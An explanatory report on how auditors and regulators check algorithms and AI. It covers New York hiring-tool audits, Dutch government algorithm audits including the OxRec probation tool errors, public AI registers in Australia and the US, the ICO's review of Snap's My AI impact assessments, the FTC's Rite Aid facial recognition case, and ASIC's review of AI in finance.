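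Both studies recommend a central repository of audits in a standard format. Gerchick and colleagues would have employers submit each audit to the enforcing agency, which would publish it and keep every earlier version available. Each audit would include the tool's version number, the date of its first use and the period the data covers. Auditors would also report selection rates for people of unknown sex or race, and publish ranges that allow for the missing data.

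A repository would make audits much easier to find, but an employer that had decided its tool was exempt would still have nothing to submit. To remove most of the employer's discretion, Wright and colleagues propose that the law cover any system that produces a simplified score or ranking of job seekers, however the employer says it uses the result. This would bring in more tools that have little influence on hiring, and auditing them would cost money. But an outsider who knew that an employer used such a system could conclude from a missing audit that something was wrong.

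Enforcement has been another weakness. It relies on complaints, according to Wright and colleagues, who knew of none when they published. Job seekers often cannot tell whether an employer used a covered tool on their application, which makes it hard for them to complain. Gerchick and colleagues were not aware of any enforcement action by DCWP.

The city took a tougher public stance in 2026. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that DCWP's commissioner, Samuel Levine, had outlined an AI strategy that emphasised enforcing existing laws. In November, the law firm WilmerHale's client alert *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advised companies to list their automated employment decision tools and plan how they would gather their compliance records if the department contacted them. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026*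 (2026) orders a study of how automated employment decision tools, as defined in Local Law 144, affect the city's own employees, but it does not change private employers' duties.

WilmerHale notes that DCWP's commissioner can issue subpoenas. Wright and colleagues say that Local Law 144 does not give DCWP proactive powers of investigation, so it is unclear how far subpoenas would help enforce it. If DCWP can use them, it could ask an employer with no published audit which hiring tools the employer has and how much weight it gives them. The students could not learn this from a website.

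## Dutch government algorithms under audit

Until 2021, the Dutch government had no list of basic requirements against which auditors could check its algorithms. The Netherlands Court of Audit, which is the country's national auditor and not a court of law, wrote one after consulting many government organisations. Its report *Understanding algorithms* (2021) presented the resulting framework, which applies to simple rule-based software as well as to machine learning. The auditors could then ask to see an organisation's internal records, which the students searching for New York's hiring audits could not do.

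The framework covers governance, models and data, privacy, and IT controls (basic safeguards such as limits on who can change a system). Ethical principles such as fairness apply to all four areas. Each item pairs a risk with a question the organisation should be able to answer. The examples below come from *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), a later report by the Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer).

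| Area | Risk | Question for the organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Nobody can control an algorithm without monitoring it | Does it monitor the algorithm regularly? |
| Model and data | Nobody can trace why the designers made their choices | Did it record the reasons? |
| Privacy | It breaks data protection law by not studying the privacy risks | Has it carried out an impact assessment, if the law requires one? |
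| IT controls | Somebody gains improper access to the algorithm | Does it change access rights when staff leave or move jobs? |

### The audit of nine algorithms

For *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), the auditors chose algorithms that were in use, had a large effect on people or businesses, and seemed most likely to cause problems. They also wanted a mix of policy areas and technologies. Because they looked for risky cases, their results do not show what share of all government algorithms would pass.

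The auditors asked each organisation to explain how it had limited each risk and to provide supporting documents. At least two auditors judged whether each safeguard was effective, and the organisation could then respond and send more evidence. If a safeguard was ineffective, the auditors rated the remaining risk as high unless the context or some other measure reduced it. An algorithm failed if a high risk remained on any important item.

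Three of the nine algorithms passed the audit. The driver testing office uses one to help decide whether people are medically fit to drive, the fines agency uses another to match traffic fines to number plates, and the Benefits Intelligence Agency uses the third to alert municipalities to welfare payments that may need checking. All three are technically simple. The fines agency's algorithm depends on address data from the vehicle authority. The agency could show the auditors a written agreement on the quality of that service and regular monitoring of faults.

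A pass meant that the organisation had shown it had measures against the risks. The auditors did not publish error rates, so readers cannot tell from a pass how many people were wrongly fined or refused a licence.

The other six algorithms failed. Three of them, which handle housing benefit, state pensions and pandemic support for businesses, failed mainly on IT controls. The other three, used by the police, the justice ministry's migration directorate and the National Office for Identity Data, each failed on several counts.

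The National Office for Identity Data uses image recognition software to assess the quality of photographs for passports and other identity documents. A supplier developed and manages the software, and the contract contained no clear agreements about the algorithm. The office therefore could not check whether the software still worked as intended, and did not know which features of a photograph the software used. The office had also not carried out a data protection impact assessment. The Algemene Rekenkamer warned that the software might, for instance, reject photographs of people of a particular nationality more often.

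The supplier may have had records that answered some of these questions, but the office, which was responsible for the software, could not produce them. The office could have tested for bias without seeing the supplier's code by running photographs of people from different groups through the software.

The police's Criminality Anticipation System uses historical data to forecast where and when the risk of incidents is high. Suppose two neighbourhoods have the same amount of crime, but the police have patrolled one of them twice as heavily and so recorded more incidents there. A system that learns from those records will tend to forecast more crime there. If the police respond with more patrols, they will record still more incidents, and the next forecasts will look even better founded.

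The police had not checked whether uneven policing in the past had biased the system's forecasts. They had collected data on nationality unnecessarily. They did not use it in the calculations, but leaving it out does not correct for uneven policing. The auditors found that nobody had done the work needed to tell whether the forecasts were biased, so the police had no record of such a check to disclose.

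All six organisations that failed also lacked a clear view of who had access to the algorithm and its data, so they could not tell whether access was limited to staff who needed it or whether only the right people could make changes. The Court of Audit had been finding this ordinary IT problem across central government for years. It can have serious effects in a system as large as the benefits system. The government told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that the automated rules for housing benefit and three other allowances calculate payments of €15.8 billion a year to 5.7 million households.

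### How the government responded

The state secretary for digitalisation accepted the shortcomings and said the organisations would fix them. In the meantime, she asked ministries to have their information and privacy officers judge whether it was responsible to keep using the six algorithms. Their assessments satisfied her that the organisations had the risks under sufficient control for the time being. The government therefore relied on its own assessments to justify continued use after an outside audit had found the evidence inadequate. Its conclusion may have been right, and switching an algorithm off also has drawbacks, because staff have to do more work by hand and may miss cases of misuse.

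Several of the audited organisations rejected some or all of the conclusions. The auditors replied that they had built the framework from existing laws, guidelines and standards, including an international standard for information security. The Netherlands Court of Audit called the responses from the police and the migration directorate "particularly worrying" because they seemed to conflict with the state secretary's intentions. It urged the responsible minister to ask both organisations to deal with the risks.

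The Court of Audit has included AI in its annual audits since 2022. In *Experiences on Auditing Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence in the Dutch Government*, two of its staff, van Noordt and Meijer-van Leijsen, write that organisations have greatly improved their records of data processing after being audited. They are describing the effects of their own employer's work, but they also report continuing problems. One organisation had a small team trying to finish more than fifty impact assessments. Organisations that do not monitor an algorithm's performance properly often cannot produce evidence that they have reduced the model's risks either.

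### The 2024 review of 433 systems

In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit published a much broader but shallower review, *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes*. In it, 70 government organisations reported 433 AI systems that they were using, were testing or had stopped using. For more than half of the systems, the organisations said they had not weighed the opportunities against the risks. For 35% of the systems in use, they did not know whether the system was performing as expected, in some cases because nobody had set goals in advance.

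Unlike the 2022 findings, these figures are self-reported, but organisations have little reason to claim falsely that they lack a risk assessment. The true number of systems without an adequate assessment could be higher, since organisations that reported assessing the risks may have done so badly. However, about two-thirds of the systems mainly supported internal work, such as turning speech into text, and many of these may need only a brief assessment.

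Only 5% of the systems appeared in the government's public Algorithm Register. Organisations did not have to register every system, so leaving one out did not necessarily break a rule. The total included 167 experiments and 141 systems that organisations had stopped using. DutchNews' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024) reported that 120 were in regular use. Even if every registered system were among those 120, the register would have covered only about a fifth of them.

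The organisations classified most of their systems as "minimal risk". The EU's AI Act imposes extra requirements on high-risk systems. Ewout Irrgang, the Court of Audit's vice-president, pointed out that this gives organisations an incentive to put their own systems in the lowest category. He wanted some form of outside oversight so that parliament could be confident that riskier systems had enough safeguards. New York employers have a similar incentive when they decide whether the hiring law covers them.

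The review does not show that any particular organisation acted on this incentive. Many of the systems summarised internal documents, and such tools may in fact carry little risk. To find out how often organisations rate the risk of their systems too low, an independent reviewer would have to reclassify a sample.

### The probation service's risk tool

In a later case, inspectors classified a system differently from the organisation using it, and a serious error had gone unnoticed for a long time. In February 2026 the justice ministry published *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, a report by its inspectorate, the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, on the three organisations that make up the Dutch probation service. The report concentrates on OxRec, a tool that estimates how likely a suspect or convicted person is to reoffend. Probation staff used it more than 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024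 when preparing advice, which prosecutors and judges can take into account.

Researchers at the University of Oxford developed OxRec from data on 37,100 people held in Swedish prisons between 2001 and 2009. It adds up points for characteristics such as age, drug misuse and employment, then uses a formula to turn the total into a probability of reoffending. For reoffending of any kind, a probability below 30% counts as low risk, 30% to 50% as medium and anything higher as high.

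When the Dutch service introduced the tool in 2018, its software swapped the formulas for detained and non-detained people. This gave detained people lower estimates of reoffending than the correct formula would have, and gave others higher ones. A second mistake classified people detained for under six months as not detained, which cancelled out the first error for them. The software also gave too few points for drug misuse, and it treated everyone as if they had no severe mental illness, which lowered the estimates for people who did.

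The model was a poor fit even without these errors. Before introducing it, the service had asked the developers to test it on data from 15,401 people in the Netherlands. Such tools are usually judged by how often they give a higher score to a randomly chosen person who reoffends than to one who does not. OxRec did so 75% of the time in Sweden but 68% in the Netherlands, where chance would give 50%. The developers lowered all the Dutch estimates because they were too high on average, but did not retrain the model on Dutch data.

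To measure the combined effect of the software errors and missing variables, the inspectors ran about 2.9 million possible combinations of answers through the service's version and a correct one. For general reoffending, the service's version gave a different risk category in about 21% of combinations: too low in 14.4% and too high in 6.7%. For violent reoffending, the category differed in about 6%.

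DutchNews' *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026) reported that the system "gets it wrong 20% of the time", but the simulation does not show this. It counted every possible combination equally, though some are common among real suspects and others rarely occur. It also compared the service's estimates with what OxRec should have produced, not with whether people went on to reoffend.

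### Records that nobody had checked

The inspectors said the probation service was transparent about using these tools. Researchers had published OxRec's formulas in a scientific journal, and the service's reports stated the tool's estimate. The service also had the source code, design documents and version history that the inspectors later used to trace the errors back to 2018. Despite having these records, the service had not tested its software enough to notice that the formulas were the wrong way round.

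The service had also not carried out the data protection impact assessment that the law required for OxRec. It had one for its advisory work as a whole, but that document did not mention algorithms.

The service also relied on its staff to correct the tool's mistakes. Their final judgement agreed with OxRec in 78% of cases, which could mean that the tool was usually reasonable or that staff deferred to it. Staff heard in a training podcast that their own judgement was as reliable as tossing a coin. They saw OxRec's estimate immediately before giving their own, but not which factors had contributed most to it.

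Outside criticism did not prompt a proper check either. In 2020 the law professor Gijs van Dijck warned that OxRec's use of a neighbourhood score could lead to ethnic profiling. The service's director, Jessica Westerik, has since said it took the warning "very seriously", according to DutchNews. But the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid found that the service had decided there was no discrimination and had taken no steps to measure or prevent it.

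The service and the inspectors also disagreed about whether OxRec counts as AI. The service said it does not, because it does not keep learning while in use, and so had not prepared for the AI Act. The inspectors replied that a system can count as AI under the Act without continuous learning. They considered OxRec a high-risk system that would have to meet most of the relevant requirements by August 2030. The service's position spared it a lot of work, as one would expect from Irrgang's argument, but the service may have believed it. *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?* (Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues, 2026) uses OxRec to examine where traditional statistics ends and AI begins.

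The inspectors told the service and the ministry about their first findings in mid-2025. The service corrected the swapped formulas that autumn and paused OxRec on 12 February 2026, the day the report came out. When an MP asked why this had taken so long, state secretary Van Bruggen answered in *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS)* (2026) that the service had needed time to agree new ways of working. The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026) says the service intends to bring the tool back once it has made all the improvements, and that the government expects to update parliament in autumn 2026.

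Westerik said she could not rule out that the errors had led to someone leaving prison too early or receiving a longer sentence, but thought it very unlikely. The government says nobody can now establish whether staff would have given different advice, because their judgement at the time cannot be reconstructed. The scores may be easier to reconstruct, since the inspectors thought the service could have retrained OxRec on the data it had collected since 2018, and it may therefore still have the answers needed to recalculate them. Recalculating would at least identify the people whom the software had put in the wrong risk category.

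## Public registers of government AI in Australia and the United States

Auditors usually ask for a register first, because they use it to choose which systems to examine. Organisations need one too, because nobody can assess or test a system they don't know about, and a minister who orders departments to switch off every unsafe system has to know which systems are running. But the Dutch government's register omitted almost all of the AI systems that organisations later reported to auditors.

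In Australia and the United States, auditors in 2026 mostly found partial registers and thin entries. A partial register is harder to detect than a missing one, because a list of forty systems looks the same whether the organisation uses forty or ninety. Even a complete register can have entries with too little detail for a reader to tell whether any of the systems works.

### Ten agencies in New South Wales

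The Australian state of New South Wales has a formal process for assessing the risks of government AI projects, called the NSW AI Assessment Framework. In *Internal controls and governance 2026* (2026), the Audit Office of NSW examined how ten agencies governed their AI. It chose agencies that used AI the most or could benefit most from it, so the results do not describe the whole state government.

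All ten agencies had a register. Six recorded all their AI, but four recorded only AI that they had assessed under the framework. Those four registers cannot help anyone find systems that still need assessing. Each would match its agency's completed assessments perfectly even if staff were using many unassessed tools.

Even a register meant to cover everything can miss AI that contractors use on an agency's behalf, or tools that staff use without approval. Vendors also add AI features to software that agencies already have, so an agency can acquire AI without deciding to buy it. An auditor could also use spending records to find some of the unlisted systems, but most of the ten agencies did not track their AI costs centrally.

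The auditors also looked at 15 projects, ten below $5 million and five above. Agencies had assessed 13 of them under the framework, and the other two went into use before it existed. Agencies had not carried out a cyber risk assessment for four of the 15. The sample is small and may overstate how often agencies assess their AI. If the auditors picked projects from the registers, the four agencies that list only assessed AI could not have contributed an unassessed project.

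The Audit Office of NSW accepts that agencies did not have to apply the framework retrospectively. But it points out that current guidance requires them to apply it throughout a system's life, so it covers old systems still in use. This makes practical sense because a system can be in use for years without working properly. The Dutch probation service, for example, used its risk tool with the wrong formulas for about seven years. The auditors want agencies to complete all the required assessments by 30 June 2027.

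Only half of the ten agencies had a formal AI strategy, and only half had their own AI policy. Some of the others relied on the state's general ethics policy, which does not cover details such as who in the agency reviews new uses of AI or where staff should report misuse. All ten had considered who was accountable for AI, and eight had considered training. But only five had considered the particular risks of AI in their risk management, four in their IT procedures and one in procurement. The state does not require agencies to change their procurement for AI, but an agency whose contract does not guarantee access to a system's test results may struggle to get them later.

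The auditors present Transport for NSW's seatbelt detection project as an example of good design. Since July 2024, the agency has used AI to search roadside camera images for people not wearing a seatbelt properly. A private company supplies the AI, and at least three people review each potential offence before a driver receives a fine. Before introducing the system, the agency had researchers at Monash University model its effects. They estimated it would prevent 17 to 26 deaths over five years. The agency has published videos explaining each stage of the process, and drivers can ask for a review or go to court.

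The auditors say early data suggests that more people are complying with the seatbelt rules. They do not report how often human reviewers reject images the AI has flagged, which would be a simple measure of its accuracy. Transport for NSW carries out regular audits and tracks metrics, so it may well have this figure. Missed offences are harder to count because the agency promptly and permanently deletes images that do not indicate an offence. This protects drivers' privacy but prevents auditors from checking them for offences the AI missed. To measure these, the agency would need people to check a sample of the images before deleting them.

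The audit's findings on AI are mostly about whether agencies had carried out assessments, with little on how good those assessments were. In the same report's chapter on cyber security, the auditors asked for the evidence behind ten agencies' ratings of their own compliance. Nine had compiled evidence, but four of those nine could not provide all of it for the requirements the auditors sampled. AI assessments could have similar gaps in their evidence.

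The only official response in the AI chapter comes from the state's Office of AI. It said that a new operational policy, which replaced the ethics policy in July 2026, would improve some of the matters the auditors had raised. The Audit Office's plans for 2026–2029 include a separate performance audit of government AI.

### Gaps in American registers

US federal law requires agencies to keep an inventory of their current and planned uses of AI and to publish it where practicable. The early inventories were poor. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, reviewed 20 agencies' inventories in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) and found that only five agencies had given comprehensive information about every use they reported. Two agencies had listed systems that they later decided were not AI. Two months later, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*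 (2024) reported that the Department of Homeland Security did not verify whether it had described the entries in its inventory correctly.

According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, had 126 active uses of AI in its inventory in June 2025. Of these, 65 were either too sensitive to publish or were research projects exempt from publication, so the public could see at most 61. GAO also found that the inventory left out some of the agency's uses of AI.

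The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) also has approved far more uses of AI than its public inventory lists. Its senior AI official said it had 139 approved uses, more than double the number of public entries, according to FedScoop's *AI use case inventory*, a page that collects the news site's coverage. The difference could include uses that the FBI is allowed to withhold or that it approved after publishing the list, so it does not show that the FBI broke any rule.

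New York City, which makes private employers publish audits of their hiring software, does not have a complete list of the AI tools its own agencies use. The state comptroller, Tom DiNapoli, audited the city's oversight of AI in 2023, examining a sample of agencies that included the police and education departments. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) describes his follow-up, which found that the city had only partly implemented his recommendations by April 2026. The city relies on agencies to report their own tools, and some risk assessments are voluntary.

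The city's technology office replied that its annual report in March had documented a record number of algorithmic tools. This does not answer the criticism, because the increase could reflect greater use of AI rather than fuller reporting. The city council has required a new Office of Algorithmic Accountability to evaluate agencies' tools and create a process for public complaints. The office was due by June, but by late summer the city had announced little beyond six positions in the budget.

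In October, a state watchdog found that Virginia had unclear rules on AI and no guidance on assessing its risks, as Mirshahi (2026) reports in *Virginia IT agency is ‘falling short’ in AI oversight, state watchdog warns*. Without such guidance, even a complete register would not show officials which systems to assess or how.

The Department of Defense had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* report of 14 October 2026. GAO examined how the department carries out its responsible AI policy. A central office issues guidance, which the military services and defence agencies are supposed to put into practice. GAO found that the central office had problems with collaboration and staffing, and recommended that it define the roles, responsibilities and meeting frequency of the forum where officials discuss responsible AI. These findings cover how the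 department organises its oversight and do not show how many of the 378 uses anyone has properly assessed.

### Full entries that contain little information

The Treasury's inspector general for tax examined five AI use cases from the IRS's inventory in a report published in September 2026. Bracken (2026), in *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*, writes that only one of the five had documents describing how staff had tested the data. IRS managers said they had carried out data quality checks on the agency's AI and acknowledged that better documentation would probably improve decisions about risk, but the inspector general found that they had not made documenting the checks a priority. The checks may have taken place, but neither the inspectors nor future IRS staff can find out what the undocumented ones covered. Cohn (2026), in *IRS's AI risk management needs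 to be improved*, adds that the agency now has hundreds of uses for AI and has not yet assessed the risks of some of them.

DHS's AI inventory has become more complete. In 2024, GAO checked the previous year's version and found that gaps remained. By February 2026, it had found the required information in the inventory DHS published that January, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). This finding did not establish whether the systems were accurate or how they affected people.

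This matters more at DHS than at most departments, because law enforcement was the most common use in the January inventory, as Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) reports. For example, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of DHS, uses an app called Mobile Fortify to identify people. The app sends images of their faces, fingerprints and identity documents to matching systems run by Customs and Border Protection (CBP), also part of DHS. EconoTimes reports that, in an updated version of the inventory, the app's entry gives the answer "Yes, sufficient monitoring protocols have been established" to a question about monitoring for harm to privacy and civil rights.

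According to the entry, ICE has used the app since May 2025 and believes its monitoring is good enough. The entry includes no monitoring results or performance rate, so readers cannot tell how often the app matches a face to the wrong person. ICE also states that it does not own, train, test or evaluate the matching models, so anyone who wants to know how accurate they are would have to ask CBP.

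Better answers would depend partly on better rules. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets the requirements for federal agencies, explicitly told agencies in its 2024 guidance to assess whether an AI system performs worse for some demographic groups. Its 2025 guidance still requires impact assessments but does not repeat that instruction.

Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argue in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that DHS and ICE have failed to meet even the Trump administration's minimal transparency standards. Their verdict is harsher than GAO's, but GAO examined an earlier version of the inventory and asked a narrower question. GAO's check of the entries also could not show whether any were missing. An earlier audit by DHS's inspector general found 66 uses of AI that the department listed internally but left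 off the public inventory without a formal justification.

### The April 2026 deadline

OMB gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to put minimum safeguards in place for "high-impact" AI. AI counts as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects people's rights or safety. The safeguards include testing before use, an impact assessment, monitoring for harm and a way to appeal. OMB told agencies to "safely discontinue" any high-impact use that did not comply in time.

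At least some agencies seem to have missed the deadline. The IRS told the inspector general that it would complete impact assessments for its deployed high-impact systems by November 2026, seven months late. Before the deadline, FedAgent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications* reported that parts of the Justice Department had not yet finished their required assessments. They said the work was in progress, and they may have finished it in time.

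The evidence is less clear for DHS, which has more than 50 high-impact uses at various stages of deployment. It did not publish information about many of their safeguards until the summer, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). DHS may have had the safeguards in place by April and been slow to update its inventory, or it may have kept using systems it should have stopped using. It did not respond to FedScoop's request for comment. OMB also lets agencies waive safeguards for particular uses, but FedScoop does not report the number of waivers, so it is unclear how many systems DHS kept running with permission.

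Some DHS systems no longer had to meet the full requirements because the department had reclassified them. CBP moved an identity tool for travellers out of the high-impact category without giving a reason, and deleted the safeguard information it had published. "CBP had previously done the work, but then deleted the evidence of it," said Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group. CBP may still hold the evidence internally, but the public can no longer see a summary of it.

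ICE reclassified a tool for reading licence plates as a pilot, although DHS had said it became operational in September 2025. Pilots are exempt from the minimum safeguards if they are limited in scale and duration, among other conditions. ICE also deleted the tool's safeguard fields, but the public lost little information because these had all read "in-progress". Those entries show that an agency can fill in every safeguard field without having finished any of the safeguards.

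ICE also retired its "Hurricane Score", which it had used since 2019 to rate how likely people were to abscond while their immigration cases were pending. The deadline may have worked here as OMB intended. Valerie Wirtschafter, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, guessed instead that the score had not helped ICE as much as the agency had hoped.

Other changes made the inventory more informative. DHS explained why it had downgraded a visa database. Bowman praised the department's new entry for a translation tool that ICE uses in immigration interviews. The entry names the supplier and describes the risks and how ICE limits them. It also gives a start date of June 2025, although the January inventory had listed the tool as not yet deployed.

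FedScoop found these changes by comparing the new inventory with the one from January. Someone who read only the new version would not know that CBP had ever published safeguards for its travellers' identity tool.

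## Regulators' investigations of companies

Companies rarely publish their risk assessments, so outsiders can seldom compare versions as FedScoop did with DHS's inventory. They can usually learn what changed only if a regulator demands the assessments and describes the changes. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, did this after Snap, the US company behind the messaging app Snapchat, launched a chatbot called My AI.

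### Five versions of one risk assessment

Snap released My AI, which runs on a language model from OpenAI, to paying subscribers in February 2023 and to all its UK users that April. Snapchat had 21 million monthly UK users by May, according to the ICO's *UK Information Commissioner issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap* (2023). In the weeks before the wider release, about 35% of My AI's daily UK users were aged 13 to 17.

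UK law requires organisations to carry out an impact assessment before using personal data in a way that is likely to create a high risk for people. The assessment must systematically describe the processing and its purposes, consider whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks, and set out measures to address them.

The ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024) describes how the regulator obtained Snap's assessment. The ICO first asked for it informally in May 2023. Snap said the assessment was a "live document" and that it was not inclined to share it yet. Two days after asking, the ICO issued a formal notice demanding every version. Snap sent the fourth version a week later, followed by the first three with redactions. It said it had removed only links to internal documents, which were commercially sensitive and not material to the inquiry. The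 ICO insisted on unredacted copies and had all four versions within 17 days of the notice. Snap later explained that its detailed privacy and risk assessments were in the documents behind those links.

Snap dated the first version of its data protection impact assessment three days before the chatbot's launch. The ICO provisionally found that each of the first four versions failed all four legal requirements. In them, Snap did not properly explain how it used people's conversations for advertising or how long it kept each kind of data. It did not clearly describe the sensitive data involved, although its daily log of problems with the chatbot showed that it was processing information about users' ethnic origin and sexual orientation. It also did not consider whether people might tell a chatbot things they would not type into a search box. The risk assessment was a table of one-word ratings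 with no reasons.

The ratings for teenagers caused Snap the most trouble. All four versions of the risk assessment rated the risk to them as "high" even after safeguards, and recorded that Snap had accepted it. A company that reaches this conclusion must consult the ICO before it starts, and Snap had not. Snap replied that the rating was a mistake. In a signed witness statement, a senior executive said that meetings just before the launch had settled on "medium", and that staff had copied the error from one version to the next without noticing. The ICO noted that this contrasted with Snap's claim to have a rigorous process, but accepted the explanation. It therefore gave more weight to an account given months later than to what the company had written down four times. The executive may well have been right, but that would mean the records were wrong about their most important conclusion.

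In October 2023 the ICO threatened to order Snap to stop processing UK users' data for My AI until it had an adequate assessment. Snap submitted a fifth version the next month. It gave user numbers and retention periods, and traced the data step by step through Snap, OpenAI and Microsoft, which supplied the advertisements. It also analysed seven risks, with reasons for each rating, the expected effect of each safeguard, and the alternatives Snap had rejected. A separate part assessed the risks to teenagers against the 15 standards in the ICO's code on children's data.

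The ICO decided in May 2024 that the fifth version, which came nearly nine months after the launch, met the legal requirements, so it had no grounds for an order. In its statement *We warn organisations must not ignore data protection risks* (2024), the ICO told companies to deal with the risks of generative AI before bringing products to market.

This outcome is good evidence that the document improved, but only weak evidence that the product became safer. The ICO did not determine whether My AI complied with data protection law more generally. It also declined to endorse Snap's conclusions, including one that users would probably be more cautious with My AI than with a search engine. Snap did change the product by rewriting the notice that people see when they first use the chatbot and giving parents a switch to turn it off on their teenager's account. Both changes could help, but the ICO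 did not report whether teenagers then shared less or how many parents used the switch.

### Alerts that nobody checked

Snap had at least assessed its chatbot before launching it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, alleged in a court complaint that the US pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores without ever testing its accuracy (FTC, 2023). Rite Aid settled, so no court has ruled on the allegations.

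Rite Aid kept a database of at least tens of thousands of people whom it suspected of shoplifting or other misconduct. Software compared camera images of shoppers' faces with the photographs in the database. When it scored two images as similar enough, it sent an alert to employees' phones, usually without the confidence score. Most entries included instructions for staff to approach the person, ask them to leave, and call the police if they refused.

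The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had not asked its first supplier whether anyone had tested the software. The contract disclaimed any responsibility for false identifications. Rite Aid ran a pilot but did not measure how often the alerts were wrong. It later switched to a second supplier, again without asking for test results. An internal presentation in favour of expanding the programme listed a single risk, "media attention and customer acceptance".

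Rite Aid could not work out the error rate once the system was running. The first supplier's software had no way to record whether an alert was correct. The second supplier's software did have one, and company policy required staff to record the outcome of every alert, but between December 2019 and July 2020 they failed to do so for about two-thirds of alerts. For example, if a store received 300 alerts and staff recorded outcomes for only 100, marking 30 as false, the share of all alerts that were false could be anywhere from 10% (if every unrecorded alert was correct) to 77% (if every one was false). Even this range assumes that staff could recognise a false match, which Rite Aid had not trained them to do.

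Employees were supposed to receive an hour or two of training, but in nearly all cases Rite Aid had no record that they received it. The training materials mostly covered how to use the software and add people to the database, with little or nothing about false matches.

Rite Aid had the system's alert logs, which contained strong evidence of errors. The FTC counted more than 2,000 alerts that came implausibly soon after another alert for the same person in a distant city. One photograph that a Bronx store had added produced over 1,000 alerts in about two months, more than 99% of them in or near Los Angeles. Staff recorded outcomes for fewer than 3% of these alerts, and marked all of those as bad matches. Rite Aid could have done this analysis at any time, although it does not give an overall error rate.

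Employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match. In another case, they called the police on a Black woman after the software matched her to a photograph of what staff described as "a white lady with blonde hair". The FTC also found that alerts were more likely to have low confidence scores in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group. This suggests more errors in those areas, though confidence scores do not measure errors directly.

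### When keeping records is itself a duty

To challenge the facial recognition programme, the FTC had to argue that Rite Aid's conduct was "unfair". Under US law, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that other benefits do not outweigh. Missing test results supported that argument but were not an offence in themselves.

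The complaint's other main charge concerned data security. Rite Aid had settled an earlier FTC case in 2010 by agreeing to run a security programme, document it fully, and hand over compliance records on request. It had since given personal information to more than 420 outside companies. In December 2022 the FTC demanded evidence that Rite Aid had checked whether those companies could protect the information.

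For many of these companies, the FTC alleged both that Rite Aid "did not maintain" such records and that it "did not produce" them. The 2010 order required Rite Aid to keep the records and to supply them, so the FTC could allege a breach without finding out whether a particular record was missing or withheld.

The complaint also shows that a record-keeping duty achieves little if nobody acts on warnings. Rite Aid often assessed suppliers by telephone and left most of the eight standard questions on its own form blank. The 2010 order required Rite Aid to hire outside assessors, who told it in January 2020 that it was not regularly reassessing suppliers' security. Different assessors reported the same problem two years later.

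A federal judge approved the new settlement in February 2024. According to the FTC's *In the Matter of Rite Aid Corporation*, the settlement banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security or surveillance for five years. Rite Aid also had to delete the images it had collected and any models or algorithms derived from them. It would need a monitoring programme for any other automated system that uses biometric information for security, and for any facial recognition it used after the ban. The programme would have to include written assessments, testing, training, documentation and an evaluation of each system, according to *FTC settles with Rite Aid over facial recognition* by the law firm Baker Botts. Rite Aid would have to stop using any system whose risks it could not control.

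The FTC announced that the order also required the company to reply in writing to consumer complaints, obtain independent assessments of its data security, and provide a yearly certification from its chief executive. The company is still reporting on itself in the certification, but a named person is answerable for its accuracy.

### 624 uses of AI in Australian finance

The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates financial services, looked for weaknesses before it had a particular case to pursue. For *Beware the gap* (2024), ASIC sent notices to 23 licensed firms in banking, credit, insurance and financial advice. It asked how they were using AI in ways that affected consumers as of December 2023, and requested the policies and other documents that governed those uses. It then met 12 of the firms to ask further questions.

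The firms reported 624 uses of AI, including some still in development. ASIC examined every use in detail at firms with only a few, and a selection at firms with many. Most uses helped staff to make decisions or work faster, and few dealt directly with customers.

Of the 23 firms, 12 had AI policies or guidance that mentioned fairness or a related idea such as bias, and 10 had policies or guidance that addressed telling consumers about AI. Some of these documents only prompted staff to consider whether to disclose it. No firm appeared to have specific arrangements for consumers to challenge an outcome influenced by AI.

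Some of the firms without such policies had little need for them. Two of the 23 firms reported no relevant AI, and another nine reported fewer than six uses. ASIC compared each firm's governance with its use of AI and judged that governance lagged behind use at two firms.

A regulator can find evidence of a model's problems in a firm's internal papers. One lender, for example, used a model to predict whether applicants would default on a loan, and the score could lead it to refuse credit or offer less. About ten months after the lender introduced the model, a senior committee received an internal report that critical documentation was missing and monitoring was poor. Rejected applicants would have had no way of knowing about this report, which described the model as a "black box" and said nobody could explain how its variables affected an applicant's score. The lender used the model for several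 more months before replacing it with a simpler one.

When asked for records, some firms needed extra time to list their AI, and ASIC suspected that they had no register or had several scattered ones. Another firm had a policy of registering every model, but found while preparing its answer that some were missing from the register.

Firms could not answer the notices with information they had never obtained. Suppliers had developed the models behind 30% of the uses, and all of the models at four firms. One firm could not identify the technique behind some of its models, and told ASIC that suppliers were reluctant to share more than marketing material. ASIC also accepted some gaps, recording no technique for 13% of the uses in operation, in some cases because firms cited commercial sensitivity.

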